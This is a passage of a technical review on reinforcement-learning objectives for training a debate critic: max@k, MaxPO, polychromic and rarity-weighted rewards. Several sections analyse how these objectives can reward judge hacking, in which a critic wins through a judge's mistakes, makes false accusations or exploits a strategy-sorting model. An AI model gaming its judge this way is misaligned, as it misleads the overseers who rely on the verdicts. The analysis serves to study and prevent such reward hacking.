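At first, max@8 still favours M. M's gradient is 3.7 times R's, compared with 5.2 times under mean reward, because M is much more common and usually beats a group of vague complaints. If R stays at 1%, M's gradient falls to zero when M reaches about 46%, and beyond that max@8 lowers M. With M at 90%, one more minor flaw adds almost nothing to seven others, while R still adds 0.4 most of the time. A gradient step of size 1 then raises R from 1% to 1.06%. Under mean reward, M's gradient is ten times R's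 at that point, and the same step lowers R to 0.97%.

Matrenok and colleagues also derived the best policy for max@k under a KL penalty. It multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that depends on the response's score and on how often the final policy beats that score. With the starting policy as the reference and a penalty strength of 0.1, their formula gives an ideal max@8 critic that uses R 29% of the time, M 14% and G 57%, whereas the ideal mean-reward critic uses R 86% of the time. Eight tries at 29% already include R in about 94% of groups, so using R more often would add little to the max@8 reward. Max@8 is useful because it can keep M from crowding out R, but a critic that argues only once would still need k lowered to 1 afterwards.

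### Hitchhiking

Before W is subtracted, the gradient formula gives every response in a group the same credit. If a group contains one R and seven Gs, all eight critiques receive a weight of 1. This reinforces weak responses just because they appear beside a strong one, which *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls hitchhiking.

Hitchhiking does not bias the gradient. Any critique in a G's place would have received the same credit from R, so this credit cancels out over enough groups. But few groups in a training run contain R, and in each of them seven vague complaints are reinforced as strongly as the refutation. The problem grows with k, since more responses then receive credit for one good response.

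Zhang and colleagues compared the shared credit with individual credit, which weights each response by its own contribution, on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with 16 responses per problem. Shared credit did worse on all five benchmarks, and its results declined as k rose from 2 to 4 to 8. With individual credit, training with a given k tended to produce the best pass@k for that k. The trends were similar when shorter correct answers scored higher. They recommend sampling at least 2k responses because groups of exactly k give noisy estimates.

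Chen and colleagues ran into the same problem with their first version of pass@k training, which split the responses into separate groups of k and gave every member its group's advantage. Drawing overlapping groups at random from 32 responses worked about as well as splitting 128 responses into the same number of groups. They then replaced the random draws with an exact average over every possible group, which removed a sharp dip partway through training.

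### Centring the credit

Expected improvement gives zero to a response that never beats the others in its group, so a response no longer gets credit just because another one scored well. But expected improvement also can't be negative. Like any reward without a baseline, it therefore includes a common push toward whatever the model happened to sample, which adds noise.

Subtracting the average expected improvement of the other responses would fix this for ordinary rewards, but here it biases the gradient because those improvements depend on response i. A strong critique reduces the other responses' expected improvements, which lowers its own baseline and gives it too much credit.

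*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, a June 2026 paper by Takashiro and colleagues, solves this with a leave-two-out baseline. For each response i, the paper's method, MaxPO, removes i from the group, calculates how much each remaining response j improves on the others, and averages the results. Each calculation leaves out both i and j, so i doesn't influence its own baseline. MaxPO then subtracts this baseline from the expected improvement. It needs at least k + 1 responses per group.

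The result has a simple form. For response i in a group of n, define three averages:

- u_i is the average best score over all subsets of size k that contain i.
- v_i is the average best score over all subsets of size k that leave i out.
- w_i is the average best score over all subsets of size k − 1 that leave i out.

Within a group, the estimate of expected improvement is u_i − w_i, the value of adding i to k − 1 others. The leave-two-out baseline equals v_i − w_i, the average value of adding someone else. Subtracting one from the other gives

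$$(u_i-w_i)-(v_i-w_i)=u_i-v_i.$$

A response's advantage is therefore u, the average best score of the size-k subsets that include it, minus v, the average best score of the size-k subsets that don't. The advantages in every group sum to zero because each subset counts toward u for its k members and toward v for the other n − k responses, and the two averages weight these contributions so that they cancel.

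Take a group of eight from the later stage, with one R, six Ms and one G, and let k be 4:

| Critique | Score minus group average | u | w | v | Expected improvement (u − w) | MaxPO advantage (u − v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.425 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Each M | 0.025 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.829 | 0 | −0.057 |
| G | −0.575 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.829 | 0 | −0.057 |

Ordinary training would reinforce all six Ms in this group. MaxPO instead penalises M and G equally, because neither raises the best score in a subset that already contains another M.

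The result also changes for the group of seven Ms and one G, in which ordinary training lowered R's probability without sampling it. Every subset of two or more contains an M, so u and v are both 0.6 for every critique. With k from 2 to 7, all the advantages are therefore zero and R's probability doesn't change. Without the baseline, k = 2 would still reinforce the Ms, because each scores higher than the G.

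Centring doesn't always reduce the noise. If the eight critiques push the model in nearly unrelated directions, the sum of their squared weights is a rough guide to the variance. In the group with one R, centring lowers this sum from 0.28 to 0.18 when k is 2, but raises it from 0.16 to 0.18 when k is 4. When k is 4, most of the expected improvements are zero before centring, so there is little common push to remove.

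### How the estimators relate

Takashiro and colleagues use u, v and w to compare methods that looked quite different in their original papers. The methods differ mainly in whether the weights are centred.

| Method | Weight, up to a constant factor | Divides by the group's spread |
|---|---|---|
| PKPO, as Walder and Karkhanis tested it | u − w | No |
| MaxPO | u − v | No |
| Chen and colleagues, for 0/1 scores | u − v | Yes |
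| Bagirov and colleagues, centred version | u − v | Yes |

For 0/1 scores, Chen and colleagues' analytical advantage is exactly (n − k)/n times u − v before they divide by the standard deviation. Bagirov and colleagues give each response k/n times u, and subtracting the group average turns this into another fixed multiple of u − v. These constant factors only change the effective learning rate. Walder and Karkhanis proposed a second estimator, proportional to u − v·n/(n − 1), whose baseline is slightly too large, but they didn't test it in their language-model experiments.

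Dividing advantages by the group's spread gives a group whose scores barely differ about as large an update as one with a decisive winner. This isn't a problem on mathematics problems with 0/1 rewards, where two scores are either equal or a full point apart. But in a debate, a group of nearly identical critiques with slightly different vote shares would produce full-sized updates from differences that may mean nothing. MaxPO's undivided advantages seem the safer choice there.

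### What centring did in training

Takashiro and colleagues first tested the estimators on random bandit problems, in which a policy chooses among a fixed set of actions with known rewards. The true gradient of max@k has an exact formula in this setting, so they could measure the error directly. Over 100 random problems, with eight samples and k = 2, the average gradient estimate approached the true gradient with and without the leave-two-out baseline. With the simpler leave-one-out baseline, the error stopped shrinking, which confirms that this baseline biases the estimate. The leave-two-out baseline reduced variance more as the number of actions grew, up to the 1,000 they tried, and reduced it most at moderate values of k.

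Another experiment used a maze in which one of two actions is right at 75% of the junctions. A policy that mostly repeats this action, which is the same kind of habit as M, does fairly well but misses the full path. Ordinary training raised the action's probability above 90%. Policies trained with the max@k methods kept it near 75% and got further through the maze, and those trained with MaxPO got furthest.

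The language-model experiments used k = 2, eight responses per problem and 0/1 rewards, so their training objective was pass@2. The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Measure | GRPO | PKPO | MaxPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | pass@1 | 40.7 | 37.2 | 39.9 |
| | pass@256 | 69.3 | 70.6 | 74.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | pass@1 | 22.4 | 20.1 | 21.8 |
| | pass@256 | 62.1 | 63.5 | 65.0 |

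The paper reports MaxPO's pass@256 gains over PKPO as 5.2% for Qwen and 2.4% for Llama, which are relative gains equal to 3.7 and 1.5 percentage points. MaxPO also recovered most of what PKPO had lost at pass@1, so at least part of that loss came from the estimator rather than the objective.

They estimated the variance on the Llama model from the running averages that the Adam optimiser already keeps of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, because computing it directly would take a lot of computation. By the end of training, this estimate was 77.4% lower for MaxPO than for PKPO, averaged over three runs of each. The two methods had produced different models by then, which may account for some of this large gap. The 1.5-point benchmark gain for Llama is hard to judge because they report no measure of spread between runs for the benchmark scores.

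Bagirov and colleagues provide a second comparison, with graded rewards. On five coding benchmarks, they measured the average share of tests passed by the best of 128 programs. The uncentred estimator ended below the untrained model on all five. The centred estimator beat the uncentred one on every benchmark, by about 3 to 19 points, but still fell short of the untrained model on two. It also divided by the standard deviation, so the comparison mixes two changes. A further version, which corrects for reusing samples from a slightly older policy, beat the untrained model on all five.

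Zhang and colleagues argue against negative weights. They point out that a log-probability has no lower limit, so pushing it down can make gradients explode, and that weights that are never negative avoid this. The concern is real, but they compared their method with shared credit, not with a centred version of itself. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) supports centring, arguing that a balance between positive and negative updates keeps training stable and diverse. The runs described above also used clipping, which limits how far one batch can move the policy. On present evidence, centring looks better, at least for small k.

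Takashiro and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes independent samples from the current policy, and that their language-model experiments cover only mathematics with checkable answers. A judge's score is both noisy and partial, and they list noisy and partial rewards among the things still to test.

### The best score is also the luckiest

Suppose eight critiques deserve exactly the same score, and the judge adds an independent, normally distributed error to each. The mean of the eight scores is unbiased, but the highest is, on average, about 1.42 standard deviations above the deserved score. If M is worth 0.6 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of eight Ms scores about 0.74 on average. A group of identical minor flaws then seems to contain a better argument, and training reinforces whichever one happened to score highest.

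If judging errors are the same size for every critique, they inflate the scores of different critiques each time and mostly add variance. The greater danger is a kind of critique that judges score erratically. Suppose a clear critique is worth 0.60 and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, while a confusing one is worth 0.50 and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.20. Mean reward is higher for the clear critique. But the best score in a group of eight averages 0.67 for clear critiques and 0.78 for confusing ones, so max@8 is higher for the confusing critiques.

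Max@k is useful for exploration because it rewards spread in scores. Nishimori and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines, one that always pays 2 and one that averages 1 but pays out rarely. With two tries, the best policy never plays the second machine if its prize is 2 or less, and plays it more as the prize grows and becomes rarer. For a prize of 10, the best policy plays it about 31% of the time. Exploring this way is sensible when the high reward is real. In debate, a rare high score may come from an unusually good refutation or from a judge's mistake, and max@k rewards both equally.

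Walder and Karkhanis describe a toy problem even closer to the worry. The reward rises towards an edge and drops to zero beyond it. With a larger k, the best policy aims nearer the edge, accepting more failures for a better chance of one near-perfect sample. A critic might similarly exaggerate a flaw as far as judges will tolerate, because seven rejected versions would barely lower its reward if the eighth succeeded.

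As with pass@k, the problem is worst when the proposer is right, because every win for the critic is then a mistake by the judge. If each worthless critique has a 5% chance of fooling the judge, a group of eight has a 34% chance of containing at least one that does, and that critique receives nearly all the credit. Training then reinforces judge hacking, which means winning through the judge's errors instead of by being right.

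### More votes, or a smaller k

The natural remedy is more votes on each critique. The table shows the effect on M, which wins each vote with probability 0.6, assuming the votes are independent. R wins every vote, so its score is always 1.

| Votes per critique | Standard deviation of M's score | Average best score of eight Ms | Apparent gap to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
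| 25 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The true gap is 0.4. With a single vote per critique, eight Ms almost always include a winner, and the advantage of graded scores disappears. Five votes restore about a quarter of the gap, and 25 restore about two-thirds. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of votes, so halving the error takes four times as many votes. Using 25 votes on each of eight critiques requires 200 judgements for one prompt.

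Votes help more against occasional false wins. If a worthless critique has an independent 5% chance of fooling each judge, requiring a majority of five judges cuts the chance that at least one of eight such critiques wins from 34% with a single judge to just under 1%.

The weakness of asking one model the same question 25 times is that the votes are not independent, because each one repeats the model's blind spots. If the errors in different votes on the same critique have a correlation of 0.2, any number of votes is no more reliable than five independent ones. And if a confident tone reliably sways the judge, more votes make the score more precise but leave it just as biased.

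Splitting the votes would deal with luck more directly, though none of these papers tried it. Half of the votes would pick the best critique in each subset, and the other half would set its score. A critique picked by luck would, on average, get the score it deserved, and the confusing critique would lose the bonus it gets from erratic scores. But each half would be noisier than the full set of votes, so the first half would sometimes pick the wrong critique. Splitting also wouldn't correct a weakness that all the judges share, because it would affect both halves.

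Lowering k reduces how much the top score overstates a critique's quality. The best of two equal critiques scores only 0.56 standard deviations too high, compared with 1.42 for the best of eight. In the running example with M at 90%, max@2 still pushes R's logit about five times as hard as M's (0.0079 against 0.0016), which is enough to stop R's decline. The effect is much weaker than with a larger k, though, since a gradient step of size 1 raises R from 1% to only 1.007%. Nishimori and colleagues, whose version allows fractional values of k, got their best results on a set of small arcade games with values between 1.2 and 1.4. For a critic facing an unreliable judge, a k of about 2 looks like a better starting point than 8.

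## Polychromic objectives: rewarding groups that are both successful and varied

Max@k can protect R only if the judge scores R above M, which a judge who only announces a winner can't do. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that once every response is correct, the ordinary training objective has the same value however the model spreads its probability among the correct responses, so a critic that always wins with M gains nothing by learning R. Hamid and colleagues' polychromic objective instead rewards variety directly, by multiplying a group's average reward by a measure of how much its members differ.

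### One score for the whole set

Hamid and colleagues call their framework set reinforcement learning. The model samples n responses independently, a function f scores them together, and training maximises the expected score:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_n\sim\pi_\theta}\big[f(x,y_1,\dots,y_n)\big]$$

The definition also excludes any f that is equivalent to ordinary training on single responses. No fixed function g(x, y) of a single response may have the same average as f for every policy. Mean reward fails this condition because g can be the reward itself. Max@k meets it because the value of one more M depends on how often the policy already produces M.

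The polychromic objective is

$$f(x,y_1,\dots,y_n)=\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x,y_i)\Big)\cdot d(x,y_1,\dots,y_n),$$

where the rewards and the diversity score d both lie between 0 and 1. In the experiments, d is the number of different kinds of response in the set divided by n, so four responses of three kinds score 0.75. Hamid and colleagues make one exception and set d to zero when all the responses are alike.

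The policy gradient gives every member of the set the same advantage:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[f]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(x,y_1,\dots,y_n)-b\big)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\log\pi(y_i)\Big]$$

A failed response can thus gain probability because it made a successful set more varied. This is hitchhiking on purpose.

Hamid and colleagues define their framework by the shared advantage and reject baselines that differ between members of a set. But as with max@k, sharing the advantage only adds noise and leaves the average gradient unchanged. The objective rewards novel failures because it multiplies reward by diversity. Under pass@n, which has no diversity term, a failure's average advantage is −p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is never positive, whether or not the set shares its advantage.

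### Sets of four from eight responses

Eight responses can form 70 different sets of four, and Hamid and colleagues use four of these sets at a time. Their follow-up paper, described below, uses all 70 and gives each response the average advantage of the 35 sets that contain it.

In the group from the MaxPO example, which has one R, six Ms and one G, each letter can stand for a different kind of critique.

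| Set of four | Number of sets | Mean score | Diversity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, G and two Ms | 15 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.413 |
| R and three Ms | 20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.350 |
| G and three Ms | 20 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.225 |
| Four Ms | 15 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.150 |

The average product is 0.285. Sets containing R average 0.377, so R's advantage is 0.092. Sets containing G average 0.305, so G's advantage is 0.021, and each M's is −0.019. Training therefore reinforces G, the vague complaint the judge scored at zero, and discourages M, the minor flaw it scored at 0.6. MaxPO penalised both equally.

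### Restarting from the middle

The tasks in the first paper take many steps, so a policy that varies only its opening may soon go back to repeating the same routine. Hamid and colleagues also encourage variety partway through by restarting from intermediate states. They build this into PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy, and call the result Poly-PPO.

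The policy produces eight complete attempts, or rollouts. In each one, the algorithm picks two states, a third and two-thirds of the way through, and runs eight new continuations from each. That makes 8 + 8 × 2 × 8 = 136 rollouts, the same budget as every other method. From each batch of eight continuations, the algorithm forms four sets of four, scores them and uses their average score as the baseline. The actions taken at the restart state receive the advantage of their set.

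In the grid worlds, the next five steps receive it too, because ordinary updates at those steps could otherwise undo the exploration. The remaining steps use the usual PPO advantage. Hamid and colleagues also needed a KL penalty, because performance collapsed on some tasks without it.

### Grid worlds and hidden graphs

BabyAI and Minigrid are simulated grids of rooms in which an agent must reach a goal, often by following an instruction such as "go to the red ball". Hamid and colleagues took small networks trained on expert demonstrations and fine-tuned them on 50 fixed layouts. Two attempts counted as different if the agent visited different rooms. The baselines were PPO and the basic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, each with and without a bonus for rarely tried actions. The table gives success rates in per cent on the same 50 layouts, averaged over three seeds.

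| Task | Before fine-tuning | REINFORCE | REINFORCE + bonus | PPO | PPO + bonus | Poly-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goto | 34.2 | 73.0 | 73.4 | 46.2 | 47.4 | 80.2 |
| Pickup | 21.4 | 39.8 | 56.0 | 33.4 | 27.8 | 63.2 |
| Synthseq | 20.2 | 45.4 | 47.8 | 32.2 | 26.2 | 47.0 |
| Bosslevel | 20.6 | 33.4 | 36.4 | 38.8 | 35.8 | 45.2 |
| Four Rooms | 70.4 | 89.6 | 92.6 | 89.2 | 78.6 | 92.4 |

Poly-PPO had the best success rate of these methods on three tasks and came within a point of the best on the other two. Its advantage grew with more attempts. On the BabyAI tasks, its pass@k kept rising until about k = 80, while the baselines levelled off at around 20 and ended below the policy they started from. When the agent started in a different room, Poly-PPO beat every baseline on all five tasks, reaching 60.6% on Goto compared with 41.3% for the best baseline.

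In the third test, Algorithmic Creativity, a small transformer had to name triangles in graphs that it could learn only from training, because the prompt didn't show them. Fine-tuning with PPO made its answers valid more often but less varied. Poly-PPO's answers were valid slightly less often than PPO's, but it found more different triangles than any other method tested, and more that were absent from the pretraining data.

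These results are evidence that rewarding variety doesn't have to reduce success. However, Poly-PPO differs from PPO in both its restarts and its objective, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. A program could also identify exactly which attempts differed by listing rooms or nodes, but no method that simple exists for arguments.

### The language-model follow-up

In *Poly-EPO*, Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) applied the objective to language models. They dropped the restarts, sampled eight responses per problem and scored all 70 sets. A second language model grouped the responses by reasoning strategy. They instructed it to ignore wording, tone and final answers, and to group a solution containing an arithmetic slip with the correct version. It also set aside gibberish and bare guesses, which received no diversity credit. They added this rule because the model being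 trained sometimes learned to produce such responses.

The Poly-EPO experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on about 53,000 mathematics problems and tested on six benchmarks. They compared Poly-EPO with GRPO and with a version of GRPO that added a bonus for responses in small clusters. Poly-EPO improved pass@k by up to 20%, with larger gains at larger k. The base model without this training overtook both GRPO versions at k as low as 32. With majority voting over many samples, Poly-EPO matched or beat the other methods, although its votes were more spread out.

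During training, the number of strategies among correct responses fell after about 200 steps with GRPO, stayed roughly flat with the added bonus, and rose steadily with Poly-EPO. This count is weaker evidence than pass@k because the model that counted the strategies also assigned the training clusters. A policy that learned to write responses which that model classified as different, whether or not they were, would produce the same curve. On two artificial tasks with infinitely many valid solutions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with Poly-EPO found more than five times as many successful strategies as one trained with GRPO.

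This is the best evidence so far that the objective works on language models, though it comes from small models and answers that a program can check. Orney and colleagues also warn that a policy may learn to exploit the sorting model, and that sorting gets harder as responses get longer.

### What makes two refutations different?

A debate version needs a rule for sorting critiques. The step a critique attacks, the kind of error it alleges, and the evidence it cites all seem relevant. For example, "step 4 divides by zero" and "step 7 assumes the conclusion" are different refutations of a proof, but "step 4 divides by zero when x = 2" and "step 4 fails because x − 2 can vanish" are the same refutation with different evidence. Counting every new piece of evidence as a new refutation would reward paraphrase, while counting only the step would merge unrelated objections to the same step.

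A practical test is to group two critiques together if one correction to the answer would resolve both. Under this test, evidence matters only when it supports a separate reason for rejecting the answer, such as a second document that contradicts a different claim.

The sorter should be a separate model that doesn't see the verdicts, so that it can't treat winning critiques as more distinctive. It should also read the argument rather than rely on the critic's description of it. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026), which rewards rare solution strategies for optimisation problems, warns that a model could attach a rare label to a program that uses a common method. A critic could likewise label its argument a "methodological objection" but repeat M. Sorting is probably easier than judging, since a model can identify that two critiques attack different steps without determining whether either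 is right.

Under the rule about arithmetic slips, a badly argued version of R belongs in the same cluster as a good one, so it adds variety only when no other version of R is in the set. Oddly, an accusation against a sound step adds variety whenever nothing else in the set makes the same accusation.

Restarts transfer to debate much more easily. Hamid and colleagues list the need to reset the environment as a limitation, but the state of a text debate is just its transcript. A trainer can copy the transcript up to any turn and sample eight continuations, provided the debaters haven't used tools that changed something outside the transcript. Each continuation still needs its own verdict. The choice of turn matters because if the critic has already written "the error is in step 4", all eight continuations will argue about step 4. Restarting before that sentence lets the critic choose a different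 step.

### Paying for false accusations

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, object that multiplying reward by diversity ranks policies wrongly. A more varied policy can score higher than one with a better average reward, and even the best policy under the objective may earn less reward than it could. They illustrate this by simulating policies over three actions, two of which earn a reward. They prefer to derive variety from uncertainty about the reward.

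The problem is easy to reproduce with a judge who only picks a winner. If diversity is measured as the number of clusters divided by n, four copies of one winning critique score 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, while four different critiques, two of which win, score 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The second policy scores twice as much, even though it would win only half the time if the critic argued once per debate, and the first would win every time.

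Part of that gap is a fair reward for having two winning arguments. A group with only one distinct winning critique isolates the effect of the false accusations. Two copies of that critique plus two different failures score 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, which is still higher than the score for four copies of the winner. Under Hamid and colleagues' convention, four copies of the winner score zero, the same as four failures.

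The polychromic objective gives a set with no successes a score of zero, however varied the set is. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their objection when they write that the objective prefers varied sets of incorrect actions to repetitive sets of correct ones. The objection does apply to sets that mix successes and failures.

It can cost a lot even so. Suppose a flawed answer has only one winning refutation, which the critic uses with probability p, and that every failed critique is different from every other. A set with w wins, where w is at least 1, contains n − w + 1 clusters and scores w(n + 1 − w)/n². Averaging over w gives

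$$\mathbb{E}[f]=p-\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)p^2,$$

which is largest at p = n/(2(n − 1)). For n = 4, the best policy wins only two-thirds of the time. For large n, it wins barely half the time. Once the critic's win rate passes two-thirds, training on sets of four rewards new false accusations and pushes the win rate back down.

The loss shrinks when more good arguments are available. The best policy for sets of four wins about 87% of the time with two equally common kinds of winning critique, and every time with three. The objective is therefore better suited to mathematics problems with several valid methods than to an answer with a single fatal flaw, where losing R does the most harm.

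A polychromic objective can also reinforce false accusations against correct answers. If one of four different accusations fools the judge, the set scores 0.25, and the shared advantage reinforces even the three that failed.

### The case for rewarding failures

The best defence of giving credit to failed critiques is that some are unfinished refutations. Orney and colleagues give the example of a programmer whose first attempts at a better algorithm fail their tests. Dropping the approach then would mean returning to a slow method that works. A critic might similarly find the right flaw but explain it too poorly to convince the judge. Mean reward, pass@k and max@k give that critique no credit for its idea, but the polychromic objective can keep the idea in use until the critic learns to argue it properly.

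They also compare the product with an added bonus. If a response's reward is r + λd, a novel failure's bonus has to exceed the average success rate p, which is impossible once p exceeds λ. The product keeps rewarding exploration as the model improves, and it has no λ to tune. In debate, this continued exploration is useful but also risky, since a critic that already wins most of its debates still has an incentive to make false accusations.

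GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations show the misranking, but they don't show that it did harm in the tasks above, where Poly-PPO succeeded at least as often as the baselines. Hamid and colleagues suggest, as future work, exploring early in training and exploiting later. Switching to mean reward at the end would remove the incentive for false accusations. Until then, however, the proposer would train against a critic that deliberately wastes some of its turns, and flawed answers would survive those debates.

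This defence is convincing for a critique that is close to working. But the objective doesn't distinguish such a critique from a baseless accusation against a step nobody else attacked, and an answer usually has many more sound steps than flawed ones.

### Counting only the critiques that win

The obvious repair is to count variety only among successful responses. *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (2026) makes this distinction when measuring diversity, because responses can easily be different and useless. Its measure of useful diversity is the number of clusters among correct responses divided by the number of correct responses. On its own this would be a poor reward, since a set with a single win gets a perfect score. Multiplied by the average reward, however, the number of wins cancels:

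$$\frac{\text{wins}}{n}\times\frac{\text{kinds of winning critique}}{\text{wins}}=\frac{\text{kinds of winning critique}}{n}$$

This is the coverage of the set. *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (2026) trains on a reward of this type, in which each distinct correct diagnosis adds one to the group's total. Apart from the factor n, its expected value is what d'Aliberti and colleagues call distinct@K.

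A milder repair keeps the original product but excludes losing critiques from the cluster count. The table applies both repairs to the group with one R, six Ms and one G, counting M as a win.

| Critique | Original objective | Only winning clusters count | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.092 | 0.095 | 0.125 |
| Each M | −0.019 | −0.009 | −0.018 |
| G | 0.021 | −0.041 | −0.018 |

Both repairs stop rewarding G and still reinforce R. Coverage also solves pass@k's problem when both critiques win, because it amounts to a separate pass@n for each kind of winning critique. With M at 90%, R at 1% and n = 8, the slope is 7.46 for R and almost zero for M. The judge has to accept both critiques but doesn't have to score R higher, and the sorter has to tell them apart.

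There is some evidence that rewarding diversity only among valid responses helps. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained mathematics models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with such a bonus and improved average accuracy over GRPO for both, though the results for pass@32 were mixed. The drawback is again that an unfinished refutation earns nothing until it first wins.

Neither repair corrects the judge's mistakes. If the judge falls for a false statistic, an invented quotation and a misleading analogy used against a correct answer, coverage counts them as three kinds of winning critique and rewards the critic for learning all three. Training only on answers known to be wrong wouldn't fully solve this, because a critic can still beat a wrong answer with a bad argument. A stricter version would count a winning critique only if a separate check confirmed the flaw it named. Such a check is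 feasible for a line of code or a step in a proof, but much harder for the questions debate is meant to help with.

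## Uniqueness-aware reinforcement learning: paying more for rare correct answers

Coverage protects R by counting the kinds of winning critique in a group. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, pursue the same aim by adjusting each response's advantage separately. They sort the responses to a problem by strategy, then shrink the advantage of those whose strategy is common in the group.

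### From sorting to advantage

The model being trained writes eight solutions to each problem. A larger model of the same family reads them all and explains which ones share a high-level plan. It is told not to separate solutions that differ only in sub-steps or details, so factoring a quadratic and using the quadratic formula count as two strategies, but two solutions that use the formula with different amounts of algebra count as one. Further prompts turn the explanation into one strategy number per solution.

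Let z_i be the ordinary GRPO advantage of response i, and let f_i be the number of responses in the group that use the same strategy, including i itself. The new advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{z_i}{f_i^{\,\alpha}},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

With α = 0 this is plain GRPO. With α = 1, a successful strategy that appears six times gets the same total credit as one that appears once. Hu and colleagues don't give the value of α they used.

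The count f_i includes failures, and the division applies to negative advantages too. Four copies of the same vague complaint therefore receive no more total penalty than one copy would, while a failed critique of a kind that appears only once receives the full penalty. The polychromic objective does nearly the opposite, since it can reward a failure for being novel.

### Six Ms, one R and one failure

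In an example group of eight critiques, six win with M, one wins with R, and one loses with G. The judge only announces a winner, so each win gets a reward of 1 and each loss gets 0, giving an average of 0.875 and a standard deviation of 0.331. The table uses α = 1 for both rarity-weighted versions. Its last row shows R's probability after one gradient step of size 1, starting from a policy with M at 90%, G at 9% and R at 1%.

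| | GRPO | Pass@4, centred | Rarity-weighted | Rarity-weighted, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of each M | 0.378 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.220 |
| Advantage of R | 0.378 | 0 | 0.378 | 1.323 |
| Advantage of G | −2.646 | 0 | −2.646 | −2.646 |
| R's probability afterwards | 0.83% | 1.00% | 0.85% | 1.04% |

Pass@4 provides no training signal here because every subset of four already contains a win. Rarity weighting still provides one, giving R six times the advantage of each M.

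But R's probability still falls, even though R was sampled and won in this group. Dividing by f_i lowers M's advantage but never raises R's. The failed critique keeps its large penalty, and most of the probability it loses as a result goes to M, the most common alternative.

The last column uses a correction from *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (Cao, Wen and Chen, 2026). It leaves the losers' advantages unchanged and rescales the winners' weights to average one, which moves credit from M to R without reducing the total. R now gains, but by a thin margin. With α = 0.8, the value chosen for the paper's experiments, the same step would take R to 0.98%.

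If all eight critiques win, every z_i is zero, so both versions need at least one loss in the group.

### What the method achieved

Hu and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and OLMo-3 families, using sorters with 32 or 72 billion. The training sets were 8,523 of the harder MATH problems, 7,000 textbook physics questions and 3,000 medical cases. They summarise each pass@k curve by its average height from k = 1 to a limit. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, and HLE is the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent.

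| Test | k up to | Before training | GRPO | Rarity-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 64 | 13.1 | 11.6 | 16.0 |
| | 256 | 30.2 | 27.3 | 33.5 |
| HLE | 64 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 13.8 |
| | 256 | 29.1 | 27.3 | 29.1 |
| Physics | 64 | 21.2 | 22.8 | 23.6 |
| | 256 | 32.2 | 30.4 | 34.7 |
| Medicine | 64 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 56.4 |
| | 256 | 68.2 | 68.6 | 69.0 |

The method beat GRPO in every row. The individual pass@k values appear as curves rather than in a table, and they show no loss at k = 1 and the clearest advantage from about k = 32. On Qwen3-8B, the method also beat two other ways of preserving exploration: DAPO, a GRPO variant designed to stop the policy narrowing, and a method that concentrates updates on the tokens where the model is least certain. Its average up to k = 64 on HLE was 21.7%, against 20.1% for DAPO and 20.5% for the token-focused method.

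The results are more mixed when the trained model is compared with the untrained one. The two tied on HLE overall, but their averages imply that the trained model led at lower k and trailed at higher k. Between k = 64 and k = 256, the untrained model solved about 35.0% of the problems and the trained one about 34.1%. On that test, the method slowed the loss of rare solutions but did not quite stop it.

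Hu and colleagues also checked by hand whether the model used more strategies. For 20 AIME problems, they collected human solutions, merged the duplicates and looked for each method among 32 samples. The trained model found more of the methods than the untrained one on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five known methods, while the untrained model found two. This is direct evidence of variety, but the comparison leaves out GRPO, so it doesn't show how much the rarity weights contributed.

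The human list also shows that sorting is hard. It has four methods for counting the ways to colour the edges of a small grid. Two of them, the "binary constraint formulation" and "interior segments casework", both split the count by how many interior edges are red and then add the same five numbers, so a sorter could reasonably put them together.

### Was it the sorting?

*Rewarding the Rare* has no experiment that removes or scrambles the sorting step, but Cao and colleagues ran one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on 1,000 problems with 64 solutions each. Their own sorter is a fixed list of 27 cues, such as a binomial symbol or the words "Case 1". In one run they kept the rarity weights but assigned solutions to clusters at random. The scores are average pass@k on AIME up to k = 128:

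| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.6 |
| GRPO with every winner's advantage raised by 5% | 33.1 |
| Rarity weights, random clusters | 34.1 |
| Rarity weights, clusters from cues | 36.2 |

Random clusters produced about two-fifths of the gain, and that part can't have come from recognising strategies. The remaining 2.1 points may come from sorting answers by strategy, but each result is from a single run. When the main comparison was repeated with three random seeds, the cue-based method's score varied by 3.1 points.

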